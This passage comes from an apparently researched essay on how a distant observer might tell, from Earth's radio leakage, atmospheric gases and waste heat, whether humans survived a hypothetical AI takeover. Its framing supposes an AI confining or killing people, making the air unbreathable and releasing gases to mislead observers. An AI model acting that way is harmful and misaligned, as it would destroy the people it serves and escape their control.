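Radio might be the best evidence of how people were living if the observer could listen to phone calls or watch television. But as with the Cosmic Call message, detecting a transmission is much easier than reading it, and ordinary leakage is far harder to read than a deliberate message.

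Claude Shannon's theory of communication sets a limit on how much information can get through a noisy channel. For a bandwidth *B*, the limit in bits per second is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where *S* is the received signal power and *N* is now the total noise power in the channel. Suppose the masts' 4 billion watts came from one perfectly coordinated transmitter and filled a 20-megahertz channel. At four light-years, each square metre would receive 2.2 × 10⁻²⁵ watts. The array's noise in that channel is equivalent to 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts per square metre, so the noise is about 1.3 million times stronger than the signal. Shannon's limit comes to about 21 bits per second. A phone call needs several thousand.

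Longer observation wouldn't help recover the signal's content, because adding up hours of signal destroys it. Even the 21 bits per second would be possible only if the sender had slowed down the message and encoded it for a very distant listener, which phone network operators have no reason to do.

Real leakage comes from millions of masts. If a million of them shared the 4 billion watts equally, the limit for each would be roughly two bits a day. Many would also be using the same frequencies at once. A phone can pick out one mast because that mast is much closer than the others, but from another star they all appear at the same point. An observer with an enormous telescope might eventually separate some of them, but would then have to break the networks' encryption.

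Older television signals were easier to notice because each station put much of its power into a narrow carrier tone. The tone could reveal Earth's rotation and orbit, but it contained no picture.

Spacecraft commands would be the easiest transmissions to read. A telescope like the Square Kilometre Array at Proxima Centauri could in principle receive about 1,250 bits per second from a typical Deep Space Network transmission while it was in the beam. That might be enough to follow the commands. An observer could learn from them which way a spacecraft was being told to turn its antenna, but very little about people on Earth.

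### Signals smeared by plasma

The long range of planetary radar depends on its tone staying extremely narrow. Stars blow out a turbulent wind of charged particles, which scatters radio waves and spreads a pure tone over a range of frequencies. Gajjar and Brown (2026), in *Exo–IPM Scattering as a Hidden Gatekeeper of Narrowband Technosignatures*, measured this effect using decades of signals from spacecraft passing behind the Sun, then estimated it for other stars.

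In a simulated survey of the nearest million stars at a frequency of one gigahertz, plasma widened a narrow signal by more than one hertz in about 70% of the systems, and by more than ten hertz in over 30%. In a search tuned to signals one hertz wide, a signal widened to ten hertz would peak at only 6% of its original strength. Large eruptions from the star could widen a signal by more than a thousand hertz, although the chance of one crossing the signal's path during a typical observation was below 3%.

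Small red stars cause most of the widening, and they make up about three-quarters of the stars in the Milky Way, according to the SETI Institute (2026), where Gajjar and Brown work. The Sun widens signals less. The formula that Gajjar and Brown fitted to the spacecraft data for Sun-like stars gives about 0.003 hertz of widening at Arecibo's radar frequency, if the signal passes no closer to the Sun than Earth is. That is less than the 0.01-hertz channel width used to calculate the 12,000 light-year figure.

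If the path comes within ten solar radii of the Sun's centre, the same formula gives about 0.6 hertz. An observer who widened the channel to match would still detect the radar, but only out to about 4,300 light-years. An observer who kept searching for a very narrow tone might miss it even at shorter distances.

Over thousands of light-years, gas between the stars also makes signals harder to detect. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches with the Green Bank* (Margot 2026) reports that the gas does not materially widen signals in searches with three-hertz channels, which are 300 times wider than the channel assumed for Arecibo. But it can make a signal twinkle, or vary in strength. Along many lines of sight, a signal strong enough to reach the nominal detection threshold has only about a 30% chance of being detected. Distant observers would probably need several attempts to confirm Earth's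 radar, and the radar might not be pointing their way again.

### Radio under the four histories

The table leaves aside any messages that the AI might broadcast deliberately.

| History | What radio might show | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| People thrive | Busy phone networks, air traffic and spacecraft communications, or very little if people have switched to quieter technology | Any of the other three |
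| People are alive but confined | Phone leakage could continue while airport radar declines | A free population that travels less or has replaced its radar |
| People are dead and industry runs on | Radar and data links could continue, perhaps around industrial sites instead of cities | A living population with automated industry |
| People are dead and Earth is left quiet | Leakage stops, apart from any satellites that keep transmitting until they fail | Living people who use cables, lasers or weaker transmitters |

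Changes in the daily pattern of Earth's radio emissions might be more useful to an observer than their total power. Phone traffic follows people's waking hours, and transmitters cluster where people live. If the peaks moved from coastal cities to deserts full of solar panels, an observer might suspect that people no longer accounted for much of the network's use. But people might also have moved, or the AI might be routing their calls through new equipment. The present pattern could also stay almost unchanged if people were confined but still had phones.

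Air travel might be a little better at showing whether people are free or confined, since people who cannot leave home do not fly. But radars also track cargo aircraft, and their signals don't depend on how many aircraft are in the sky.

### What silence would mean

Extinction can cause radio silence, but so can ordinary changes in technology. Television has moved from powerful masts to cables and the internet, and optical fibre leaks no radio. Saide and colleagues note that millions of weaker transmitters have replaced the few thousand strong ones that dominated leakage in 1978. *Blink and you'll miss it (2025)* predicts that the move towards low-power signals spread over wide bands will continue, mostly at higher frequencies.

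A network that cut its power by a factor of 100 would be detectable from only a tenth of the distance, according to the detection formula. Spreading the same power over a band 10,000 times wider would have the same effect. Engineers make both changes for practical reasons, so a network can become harder to detect even if just as many people are using it.

Lasers could also replace the Deep Space Network's radio beams. Fan and colleagues describe a possible beam 0.2 arcseconds wide, compared with about 137 arcseconds for the network's narrowest radio beam. Much less light would spill past the receiving spacecraft, and if the spacecraft were orbiting a planet, the planet might block that light. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that one of NASA's existing laser transmitters would be detectable from 5.9 light-years away, but only by someone in its beam. Humanity's radio signals could therefore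 fade even as it spread through the solar system.

The fading is not inevitable. Saide and colleagues expect phone networks to leak more as 5G spreads, with more masts and wider bands. *Blink and you'll miss it* points out that narrow signals are an efficient way to be noticed at any level of technology, so a civilization might keep some transmitters that are easy to find.

How the signals ended would be better evidence than the silence itself. People took decades to replace television masts, so if every kind of leakage stopped within a few weeks, an observer would have more reason to suspect a disaster. However, an AI could also replace a communications network much faster than people could. With Garrett's method, an observer ten light-years away would need about six weeks of continuous data for each measurement, which is quick enough to distinguish a sudden stop from a gradual decline.

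Only an observer who detected the leakage before it stopped could make that comparison. On the more cautious estimates, an observer 60 light-years away with human-level equipment would never have detected Earth's phones or television, and might at best have picked up a few minutes of spacecraft commands a year. That observer would detect little difference between the years before the takeover and the radio silence after it.

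## Reading changes in the atmosphere

Furnaces, engines and farms change the air, so an observer who detects no radio signals from Earth could still find evidence of industry in its atmosphere. The observer doesn't have to be in the path of a radio beam, and some industrial gases stay in the air long after the factories that made them have closed.

### Separating Earth's light from the Sun's

From 32.6 light-years (10 parsecs) away, Earth and the Sun appear a tenth of an arcsecond apart, about the width of a two-centimetre coin seen from 41 kilometres. A telescope blurs every star into a small disc with faint rings around it. With a six-metre mirror and green light, the disc is about 0.02 arcseconds wide. Earth would lie well outside the Sun's disc, but the surrounding rings would still be far brighter than the planet.

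A device called a coronagraph removes most of this glare. A mask covers the image of the star, and a second screen catches the starlight that bends around the mask's edge. Mirrors that change shape by tiny fractions of a wavelength cancel much of the rest. The observer then takes two images, turning the telescope between them, and subtracts one from the other, which removes most of the leftover starlight and leaves the planet.

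The blur grows with wavelength. At 1.6 micrometres, in the near-infrared, Earth would be less than two blur-widths from the Sun, and many masks would cover both. At 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, a six-metre telescope could not separate them at all. The Large Interferometer for Exoplanets (LIFE), a proposed group of space telescopes flying in formation, would avoid this problem by combining light from several mirrors. Light waves from the star would arrive in opposite phase and cancel, while light from the planet would arrive at a slight angle and remain detectable. Telescopes can also detect a planet's own heat in the mid-infrared, where the Sun outshines Earth only about ten million times.

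Humans have neither instrument yet. *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches* (2026) describes the Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO) as a mission that NASA is studying and aims to launch in the 2040s. The science cases in *Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026) include a search for nitrogen dioxide, artificial greenhouse gases and city lights. LIFE is less advanced. According to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, it was still a concept in late 2025, recommended for study by the European Space Agency but not approved.

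### Identifying a gas

Kopparapu, Arney and colleagues (2021), in *Nitrogen Dioxide Pollution as a Signature of Extraterrestrial Technology*, show how the test for a single gas works. They calculated the spectrum of an Earth-like planet with nitrogen dioxide in its air and again without it. At each wavelength, they divided the difference between the two spectra by the expected noise, then combined the results:

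total SNR = √(SNR₁² + SNR₂² + SNR₃² + …)

If 25 wavelength bands each had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, their combined ratio would be 5. The gas could therefore pass the detection threshold even though no single band would be convincing evidence of it.

This test assumes that the observer already knows everything else about the planet. In practice, the observer has to estimate its gases, clouds, air pressure and size together by searching for combinations that reproduce the spectrum. *On the Impact of Correlated Noise and Spectral Resolution* (2026) simulated this for an Earth-like planet, and the ranges below come from one set of its results.

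| Gas | True amount | Range from HWO | Range from LIFE | Range from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 21% | 1.4–51% | Almost no information | 2–34% |
| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | 400 | 0.2–6,900 | 51–1,000 | 33–320 |
| Ozone (parts per million) | 0.7 | Almost no information | 0.2–1.9 | 0.09–0.4 |

The observer would learn that the planet has oxygen, but not whether there is enough to breathe. With both telescopes, the estimated ranges for carbon dioxide and ozone narrow but miss the true values. The best estimate of ozone is a quarter of the real amount, so the observer might wrongly think that Earth had lost most of its ozone layer.

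### Nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel

Nitrogen dioxide is the industrial gas that HWO has the best chance of detecting on a planet like present-day Earth. Engines and power stations mostly emit nitric oxide, which reacts with ozone to form nitrogen dioxide, often within minutes. Sunlight splits some of it back into nitric oxide, and other reactions turn it into nitric acid, which rain washes out. Kopparapu and colleagues estimate that humans emit 32 million tonnes of nitrogen a year in these gases, while soil bacteria and lightning produce about 10.6 million.

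The gas absorbs strongly between 0.25 and 0.6 micrometres, where few other gases in Earth's air do. The two published estimates of how far away an observer could detect it look very different:

| | Kopparapu and colleagues | Sheikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 15 metres | 6 metres |
| Observing time | About 400 hours | 300 hours |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Present-day emissions | Supposed global peak of 1980 |
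| Distance | 32.6 light-years | 5.7 light-years |

Both assume a Sun-like star, a cloudless planet and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. Most of the difference comes from the mirror. Besides collecting more light, a larger mirror blurs the planet over a smaller patch of sky, which contains less background light. When that background dominates the noise, the detection distance is proportional to the mirror's diameter and, as with radio, to the fourth root of the observing time. Scaling the 15-metre result to the smaller telescope gives

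32.6 × (6/15) × (300/400)^¼ ≈ 12 light-years

At the original 32.6 light-years, the six-metre telescope would need about 15,600 hours, or nearly two years of continuous observation.

The published distance of 5.7 light-years is less than half the 12 light-years, even though Sheikh and colleagues assumed more nitrogen dioxide, which should have increased the distance. Their description of the scaling doesn't explain the difference.

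The nitrogen dioxide concentration they assumed also looks wrong. They used 113 parts per billion (ppb), which they call the highest global concentration, and cited the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). But EPA's *Nitrogen Dioxide Trends* covers only monitors in the United States, and almost all of them are in high-traffic urban areas, according to EPA's *Ambient Concentrations of Nitrogen Dioxide*.

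113 ppb would be too high even as a yearly average for those monitors. In 1981, only six of the 69 long-running sites were above the annual limit of 53 ppb. The 113 ppb figure fits EPA's record of short-term peaks much better. For that record, EPA takes the most polluted hour of each day and reports a level that only the worst 2% of days exceed. In 1982, 12 of the 29 sites in the record were above 100 ppb.

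*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* uses global figures for all nitrogen oxides of 2 ppb today and 0.1 ppb before farming. The threefold fall since 1980 is also an American trend, although the abstract of Kopparapu and colleagues' paper calls it global. If Sheikh and colleagues tripled the signal to represent 1980, removing that increase would shorten their detection distance to about 3.3 light-years, less than the distance to the nearest star.

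A fair estimate is therefore that a six-metre telescope could detect today's nitrogen dioxide from about 3 to 12 light-years away. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* says that researchers have not yet properly calculated whether HWO could detect the present level. Clouds would make the observation take longer. Haze is a more serious problem, because particles about half a micrometre across can absorb light in the same pattern as nitrogen dioxide. Kopparapu and colleagues accept that this would make it hard to identify the gas with confidence.

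### Refrigerants and farms

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, would be better evidence of industry because they have almost no natural sources. But today's air contains only about 0.23 ppb of CFC-11 and 0.52 ppb of CFC-12, and both absorb mainly in the mid-infrared, beyond HWO's range.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* simulated ten days of observation with LIFE from 32.6 light-years. The spectrum of present-day Earth differed slightly from that of Earth before farming, partly because of CFC-12. CFCs stood out more clearly in the simulated future atmospheres that had more than three times today's levels.

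On farms, fertilizer and manure release ammonia, soil bacteria turn some of the added nitrogen into nitrous oxide, and cattle and rice fields produce methane. The air now has about five times as much ammonia, twice as much nitrous oxide and three times as much methane as it did before farming. All three gases also have natural sources, so the evidence for farming is finding them together in unusual amounts. In the LIFE simulations, the combination became evident at twice today's levels or more.

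*Disruption of a Planetary Nitrogen Cycle as Evidence of Extraterrestrial Agriculture* (2022) points out that a civilization may not burn fuel for long, because fuel runs out and the fumes do harm. People would still need to eat, so gases from farming are better evidence than exhaust fumes of whether anyone is alive. But farms can also grow fuel or feed animals, and people could eat food made in factories.

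### What repeated measurements add

The rate at which carbon dioxide changes reveals more about industry than a single measurement, which reveals little because the gas also makes up 96% of the atmosphere of Venus, where there is no industry. Human activity releases about 40 billion tonnes a year. Sheikh and colleagues note that this is ten times the rate during the Paleocene–Eocene thermal maximum, an ancient warming that involved one of the fastest natural releases in recent geological history.

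An observer would need much better measurements than those in the simulation above to follow the rise in carbon dioxide. *Bayesian Analysis for Remote Biosignature Identification on exoEarths (BARBIE) IV* (Hagee, Latouf and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 wavelength bands for detecting the gas and recommended that HWO's coronagraph cover wavelengths up to 1.68 micrometres. Measuring a change in the gas would still be harder than detecting it. Even with HWO and LIFE together, the measurement simulated above was uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. At the present growth of roughly 3 parts per million a year, carbon dioxide would take nearly 300 years to triple.

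Comparing measurements of the same planet can remove some errors. A steady haze that distorts every spectrum in the same way matters less when the observer looks only for differences. But each measurement adds its own noise. Suppose an observer detects nitrogen dioxide with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, and the gas then vanishes. A second measurement of the same quality would show a drop of only about 3.5 times the combined noise (5/√2). To raise that to 5, the observer would have to spend twice as long on each measurement.

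Confining people during the COVID-19 lockdowns had a small effect on the atmosphere. Kopparapu and colleagues report that nitrogen dioxide over cities fell by 20–40%. Even if it had fallen by 40% across the whole planet, a distant observer could have missed the change. If the nitrogen dioxide signal was initially five times the noise in each measurement, the drop between two measurements would be only 1.4 times their combined noise, which could easily be chance.

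A larger fall in nitrogen dioxide might have nothing to do with confinement. EPA's *Overview of Nitrogen Dioxide (NO2) Air Quality in the United States* (2025) estimates that US emissions of nitrogen oxides from human activity fell by 73% between 2002 and 2024. Engines and power stations had become cleaner, while Americans were still free to drive.

Some patterns over time would reveal more about decisions. Vidal and colleagues suggest that an industrial gas that rises and then falls fairly quickly could indicate planet-wide regulation, as happened with CFCs. An observer might reasonably conclude that someone had noticed the damage and acted, but could not tell whether it was a human government or an AI.

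### The years after industry stops

If all industry stopped, its gases would disappear at very different speeds. On warm, sunny days, the nitrogen oxides from morning traffic can be almost completely converted into other compounds by late afternoon, according to EPA. For a gas with lifetime τ and no new emissions, the amount left after *t* years is

C(t) = C(0) × e^(−t/τ)

CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 50 years and CFC-12 about 100.

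| Time since industry and farming stopped | State of the air |
|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Nitrogen dioxide and ammonia have fallen to natural levels |
| 30 years | Most of the extra methane has gone |
| 100 years | About 14% of the CFC-11 and 37% of the CFC-12 remain, along with some of the extra nitrous oxide |
| 1,000 years | The CFCs have practically gone, but some of the extra carbon dioxide remains, as does about a third of the sulfur hexafluoride, a gas used in electrical equipment |
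| 10,000 years | Over 80% of the industrial carbon tetrafluoride, a by-product of aluminium smelting, remains |

The oceans and plants would absorb much of the excess carbon dioxide within a few centuries, but roughly a fifth of it would stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years.

The mixture could also help date the shutdown. Today's air has 2.3 times as much CFC-12 as CFC-11, and after a century without emissions it would have about six times as much. In practice the change would be slower at first, because abandoned refrigerators and insulation would keep leaking.

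Vidal and colleagues call the longest-lived gases "chemical fossils", because they could outlast the civilization that made them. Carbon tetrafluoride has a lifetime of about 50,000 years. But the atmosphere contains only about 85 parts per trillion of it, and some of that is natural. In the LIFE simulations it became obvious only at around 125 times the present level.

With telescopes like HWO and LIFE, the observer might therefore see the nitrogen dioxide disappear and not much else. That would show only that large-scale burning had stopped. An AI that ran its factories on solar or nuclear power could produce the same change while industry kept growing.

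### Signs that a civilization has destroyed itself

*Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) examines what an astronomer might see if a civilization like ours wiped itself out. It covers only disasters that are self-inflicted, technically plausible and complete.

Nuclear war would begin with a flash of gamma rays that would be faint by astronomical standards. Stevens and colleagues calculate that if every nuclear weapon on Earth exploded, an observer would have to be within about eight times the Earth-Sun distance for the flash to look as bright as a nearby gamma-ray burst. The flash would have to be at least a billion times more energetic to be detectable from outside the solar system.

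The aftermath would be easier to detect. Radioactive fallout would make the upper atmosphere glow, and a green line of oxygen at 558 nanometres could become ten times brighter for several years. The explosions would also create nitrogen oxides, which would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Stevens and colleagues give 5,000 tonnes of these gases per kilotonne of explosive power, a thousand times the standard estimate of about 5,000 tonnes per megatonne. On the standard estimate, the six million kilotonnes they assume would produce some 30 million tonnes, less than half of what human activity emits in a year. The war would do more damage to the ozone layer than that comparison suggests, because its gases would rise much higher than those from traffic.

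Smoke and dust would hide some of these signs. The dust could be evidence if the observer had previously seen clear air, but an asteroid impact could look similar. Stevens and colleagues conclude that an observer would need several independent signs in quick succession to confirm a nuclear war.

An engineered disease that killed only people would leave even less to see. Stevens and colleagues estimate that the decaying bodies would release about 100,000 tonnes of methanethiol, a sulfur gas, over roughly a year. Sunlight would quickly break it down into products including ethane, which also lasts less than a year, so the observer would have to be watching at the right time. Unless industry also stopped, everyone on Earth could die with almost no visible change in the atmosphere. If the disease killed every animal, decay gases could remain high for about 30 years.

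CFCs might show that something had changed, but not what it was. Stevens and colleagues say that if the long-lived ones remained while the short-lived ones disappeared, the civilization might be extinct, might have just stopped making CFCs, or might have passed through a technological "singularity" and stopped polluting because its technology had improved.

### The dispute over K2-18b

Astronomers have already argued publicly over a faint gas on the planet K2-18b, which is about 124 light-years away and is larger than Earth but smaller than Neptune. It transits a small red star, so astronomers can study its atmosphere with the James Webb Space Telescope.

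In April 2025 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at the University of Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulfide or a closely related gas. On Earth, dimethyl sulfide comes overwhelmingly from marine life. The signal was about three standard deviations above the noise, which chance alone would produce about three times in a thousand.

Other astronomers reanalysed the data within weeks. Jake Taylor at the University of Oxford found that a flat line, with no gas features, fitted the new observations well enough. Luis Welbanks and colleagues tried a longer list of gases and found that several others could explain the spectrum. Rafael Luque and colleagues combined the new data with earlier observations and judged the evidence for dimethyl sulfide insufficient.

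Researchers also disagreed about whether dimethyl sulfide, if present, would be evidence of life. Vidal and colleagues (2026) call the presence of life on K2-18b "highly speculative" and cite research on how the gas might form without life. They also cite a 2026 search that used two sites to look for radio signals from the planet and found no good candidates.

An observer studying Earth would face the same two disputes over nitrogen dioxide. The test used by Kopparapu and colleagues compares air that contains the gas with air that doesn't. A high score rules out the gas-free air in that comparison, but not haze that absorbs the same colours. If the observer established that the gas was there, lightning and soil bacteria would remain possible sources, and the observer would have to work out how much gas they could supply on a planet it had never visited.

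### The atmosphere under the four histories

The table leaves aside gases that an AI might release or remove in order to mislead observers.

| History | What the air might show | What could look the same | Would the air stay breathable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People thrive | Farming gases continue, while nitrogen dioxide may fall as energy becomes cleaner | A confined population that eats the same food | Yes |
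| People are alive but confined | Farming gases continue, and nitrogen dioxide may fall because people travel less | A free population with electric vehicles | Probably, though people could live in sealed buildings |
| People are dead and industry runs on | Farming gases fall, while industrial gases may rise or fall | Living people who eat factory-made food | Only if the AI leaves the oxygen alone and keeps poisonous gases low |
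| People are dead and Earth is left quiet | Nitrogen dioxide falls within days, and CFCs fade over centuries | Living people who have given up burning fuel and conventional farming | Yes, for millions of years |

Farming gases are the most useful clue to whether people are alive, but at today's levels they would be hard to detect even with the LIFE telescope. Breathing would not help, because crops took the carbon we exhale from the air. Eight billion people exhale roughly three billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but this adds almost nothing to the total in the atmosphere.

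Oxygen in Earth's atmosphere is very weak evidence that people are alive, because it would remain long after they were gone. Plants and plankton would go on producing it without people, and the air already holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes. Burning every plant on Earth would use up only about 0.1% of that. If photosynthesis stopped completely, reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would still take millions of years to remove the remaining oxygen.

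An observer would learn much more from air that had become unbreathable. An AI might remove oxygen because oxygen corrodes machinery, or let carbon dioxide build up because it had no reason to care. At 4% carbon dioxide, a hundred times today's level, the air would be dangerous to people, and LIFE could probably detect the change. An observer might miss a more potent poison such as hydrogen cyanide, which can kill within minutes at about 300 parts per million.

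Low oxygen would be harder to confirm than high carbon dioxide. People can lose consciousness when oxygen falls to about 10%, well inside the 2–34% range that HWO and LIFE together gave for an ordinary Earth, so the observer would need better measurements to notice such a fall. A complete loss of oxygen would be easier to see. People could not live normally outdoors in either case, but some could still be alive in sealed habitats.

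## Looking for waste heat and large structures around the Sun

An AI could stop its transmitters from leaking and its factories from polluting, but it could not run them without giving off what astronomers call waste heat. A computer turns practically all of its electricity into heat, and most other machines eventually do the same. In space, the only practical way to lose heat is to radiate it as light, which is infrared for anything near room temperature.

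Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, explains why better engineering can't eliminate waste heat. Sunlight carries some entropy, a measure of disorder. No machine can destroy entropy, so some energy has to leave as heat to carry it away. A machine could send the rest of the energy out in a radio beam, but a computer has none left over to send. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) concludes that computers powered by a whole star would have to re-emit nearly all the energy they absorbed.

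In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for this heat. He reasoned that a civilization whose energy use kept growing might eventually surround its star with collectors, which would glow at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. Dyson had in mind a swarm of separate objects, each in its own orbit, rather than the solid shell people often picture. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, shows that the star's gravity would not keep a shell centred, so it could drift into the star.

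### How warm a Dyson swarm would be

Suppose a swarm captures all the Sun's light and radiates the heat from its outer side. When the energy going out matches the energy coming in,

L = 4πR²σT⁴

where *L* is the Sun's output (3.8 × 10²⁶ watts), *R* is the swarm's radius, *T* is its temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A larger swarm has more surface to radiate from, so it can be cooler. One astronomical unit (au) is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

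| Radius of the swarm | Temperature | Wavelength where its heat peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 au (Mercury's orbit) | 633 K (360°C) | 4.6 micrometres |
| 1 au (Earth's orbit) | 394 K (121°C) | 7.4 micrometres |
| 1.7 au (a little beyond Mars) | 300 K (27°C) | 9.7 micrometres |
| 100 au | 39 K (−234°C) | 74 micrometres |

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) points out that an observer would measure the temperature of a swarm's outermost radiating surface, which need not match the temperature its inhabitants prefer. A reading of 27°C therefore wouldn't show that the inhabitants find that temperature comfortable.

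If a partial swarm captures a share γ of a star's light, the starlight drops to (1 − γ) of its normal level and the swarm emits γ × *L* as heat. When γ is small, the star dims only slightly in visible light but can brighten greatly in the infrared, because a Sun-like star emits little at those wavelengths. A 300 K swarm that captured 1% of the Sun's light would dim the visible Sun by 1% and make it about seven times as bright at 12 micrometres. Even a swarm that captured 0.01% would add about 6% to the Sun's brightness at that wavelength.

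### How far growth would have to go

Humans use about 20 trillion watts of power, roughly 1/6,000 of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Earth's interior releases more than twice as much heat. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 billion watts, or about a quarter of 1% of human power use. The agency expected the figure to more than double by 2030, which would still be far too little for a distant observer to notice.

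| Power use | Multiple of today's | Number of doublings | Time at 1% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the sunlight Earth absorbs | 6,000 | 13 | 870 years |
| 0.01% of the Sun's output | 1.9 billion | 31 | 2,100 years |
| 10% of the Sun's output | 1.9 trillion | 41 | 2,800 years |
| All of the Sun's output | 19 trillion | 44 | 3,100 years |

An observer that could predict the Sun's normal infrared brightness to within 1% might notice the 0.01% swarm. Human searches of millions of stars could mostly detect only swarms nearer 10%.

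Growth on this scale would harm people if it stayed on Earth. If fusion reactors released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much as it does now. Its average radiating temperature would rise from about −18°C to 30°C, and the ground would be hotter still. An observer who measured this temperature would have good reason to think nobody was living outdoors. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. To use thousands of times more power and still let people live normally, an AI would therefore have to put most of its machines in space.

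A future civilization on Earth might not want enough power to need large structures around the Sun. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* describes ten possible futures for Earth over the next thousand years, and only one has the rapid growth that could lead to expansion between stars. Three settle into zero growth, and two collapse to a stable state.

### How fast an AI could build a swarm

Humans have barely started building structures that collect sunlight in space. Wright (2023) estimates that solar panels in Earth orbit cover very roughly 0.1 square kilometres, enough to block about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light. He calculates that a shell around the Sun at Earth's distance, one centimetre thick, would need about as much material as Earth contains.

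Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in Six Hours*, describe a much thinner swarm closer to the Sun. Machines mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors, which power further mining. They assume that each round of collectors takes five years to make and put in place, and that half of Mercury is usable. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, that half would have a mass of about four kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the material extracted in the last four.

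The estimate shows that Mercury holds enough material and the Sun supplies enough energy. It is much weaker evidence for the schedule, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock. Delays in each round of copying would also add up. If the schedule is roughly right, a distant observer might detect nothing for decades and then see the Sun change within a few years.

### Seven candidate stars

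Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, searches for partial swarms around other stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) started with about five million stars within 980 light-years. NASA's WISE telescope, which mapped the whole sky in infrared, had detected around 320,000 of them at both 12 and 22 micrometres. The team compared these stars with 220,745 models of stars with swarms, in which the swarm was at 100–700 K and captured at least 10% of the star's light.

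Software removed stars that fitted the models badly, lay in dusty nebulae or looked young, because young stars often have warm dust around them. Removing those with weak signals left 368. The team inspected these by eye and rejected 328 because they were blended with another object, and others because their images were irregular or cloudy. The seven remaining candidates were all small red stars. A finer comparison suggested swarms that captured between 3% and 16% of the stars' light.

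Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, found that the stars looked ordinary, and the spectra they obtained showed none of the usual signs of youth. That made dust a less plausible explanation. The infrared could still have come from something behind the stars, because WISE blurs together sources within about 6 arcseconds of each other at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22.

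| Candidate | Evidence by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| D and E | The James Webb Space Telescope found a bright infrared galaxy about one arcsecond from each star |
| G | Radio telescopes found an active galaxy more than five arcseconds away, and it dominates the infrared |
| B and C | The infrared appears to come from a point about three arcseconds from each star, where other telescopes detect faint objects |
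| A | A radio source that resembles an active galaxy lies almost exactly behind the star |
| F | No background source found |

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report the Webb observations in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper. They estimate that star D supplies only about 2% of the light at 15 micrometres and star E about 10%, with the galaxies supplying the rest. Neither star shows any sign of a swarm.

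Suazo and colleagues had judged background galaxies too rare to explain most of the candidates. But they applied the odds of a chance alignment only to stars that WISE had detected at both wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may be in that group because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared.

Candidate F is still unexplained, but the lack of a convincing contaminant in older images is weak evidence for a swarm. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, searched those images and found none for D, E or F, but Webb then found galaxies behind D and E. Webb is not due to observe F under the same programme.

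An observer that had watched the Sun before and after an AI built a swarm could more easily tell the swarm from a background galaxy. A swarm absorbs visible light and re-emits the energy as infrared, whereas a background galaxy adds infrared without dimming the Sun. If the Sun lost 10% of its visible light over a few years and gained the same amount of energy in the infrared, a chance alignment with a galaxy would be a poor explanation. New dust from colliding planets could still cause a similar change.

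### Whole galaxies and very cold swarms

The Ĝ survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology) searches for civilizations that have spread across entire galaxies. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, explain that the survey's original search covered about 100,000 objects but could rule out only swarms that took more than roughly 50–80% of a galaxy's starlight. Ordinary dusty galaxies looked too similar. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) calls this resemblance a key limitation of searches that use only mid-infrared light.

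Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies, using brightness in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. They added artificial swarms to the data in 1,419 tests. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4–5% of the starlight. The models explained the light from all the real galaxies without a swarm. The team concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

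In a galaxy like the Milky Way, 4% of the starlight is roughly the output of a billion Suns. An observer in another galaxy using this method would miss a swarm around the Sun alone, even if it were complete.

Very cold swarms could also escape these searches. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, so a computer at 39 K could in principle do nearly eight times as much with each joule as one at 300 K. But a full swarm at 39 K would need about 3,400 times the radiating area. Wright's 2023 paper concludes that a limited supply of material usually does more in a small, hot swarm. *Slysh haloes* (2026) accepts that swarms would stay fairly warm if material were the main constraint. It argues that a civilization trying to make its energy last for cosmic timescales would run much colder, and that astronomers should look for its heat at wavelengths approaching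 a millimetre.

### A swarm that leaves Earth in sunlight

Earth is a small target. It blocks a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4π*a*², where *a* is the distance to the Sun. Its share of the light is therefore

r² / 4a² = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹)²) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

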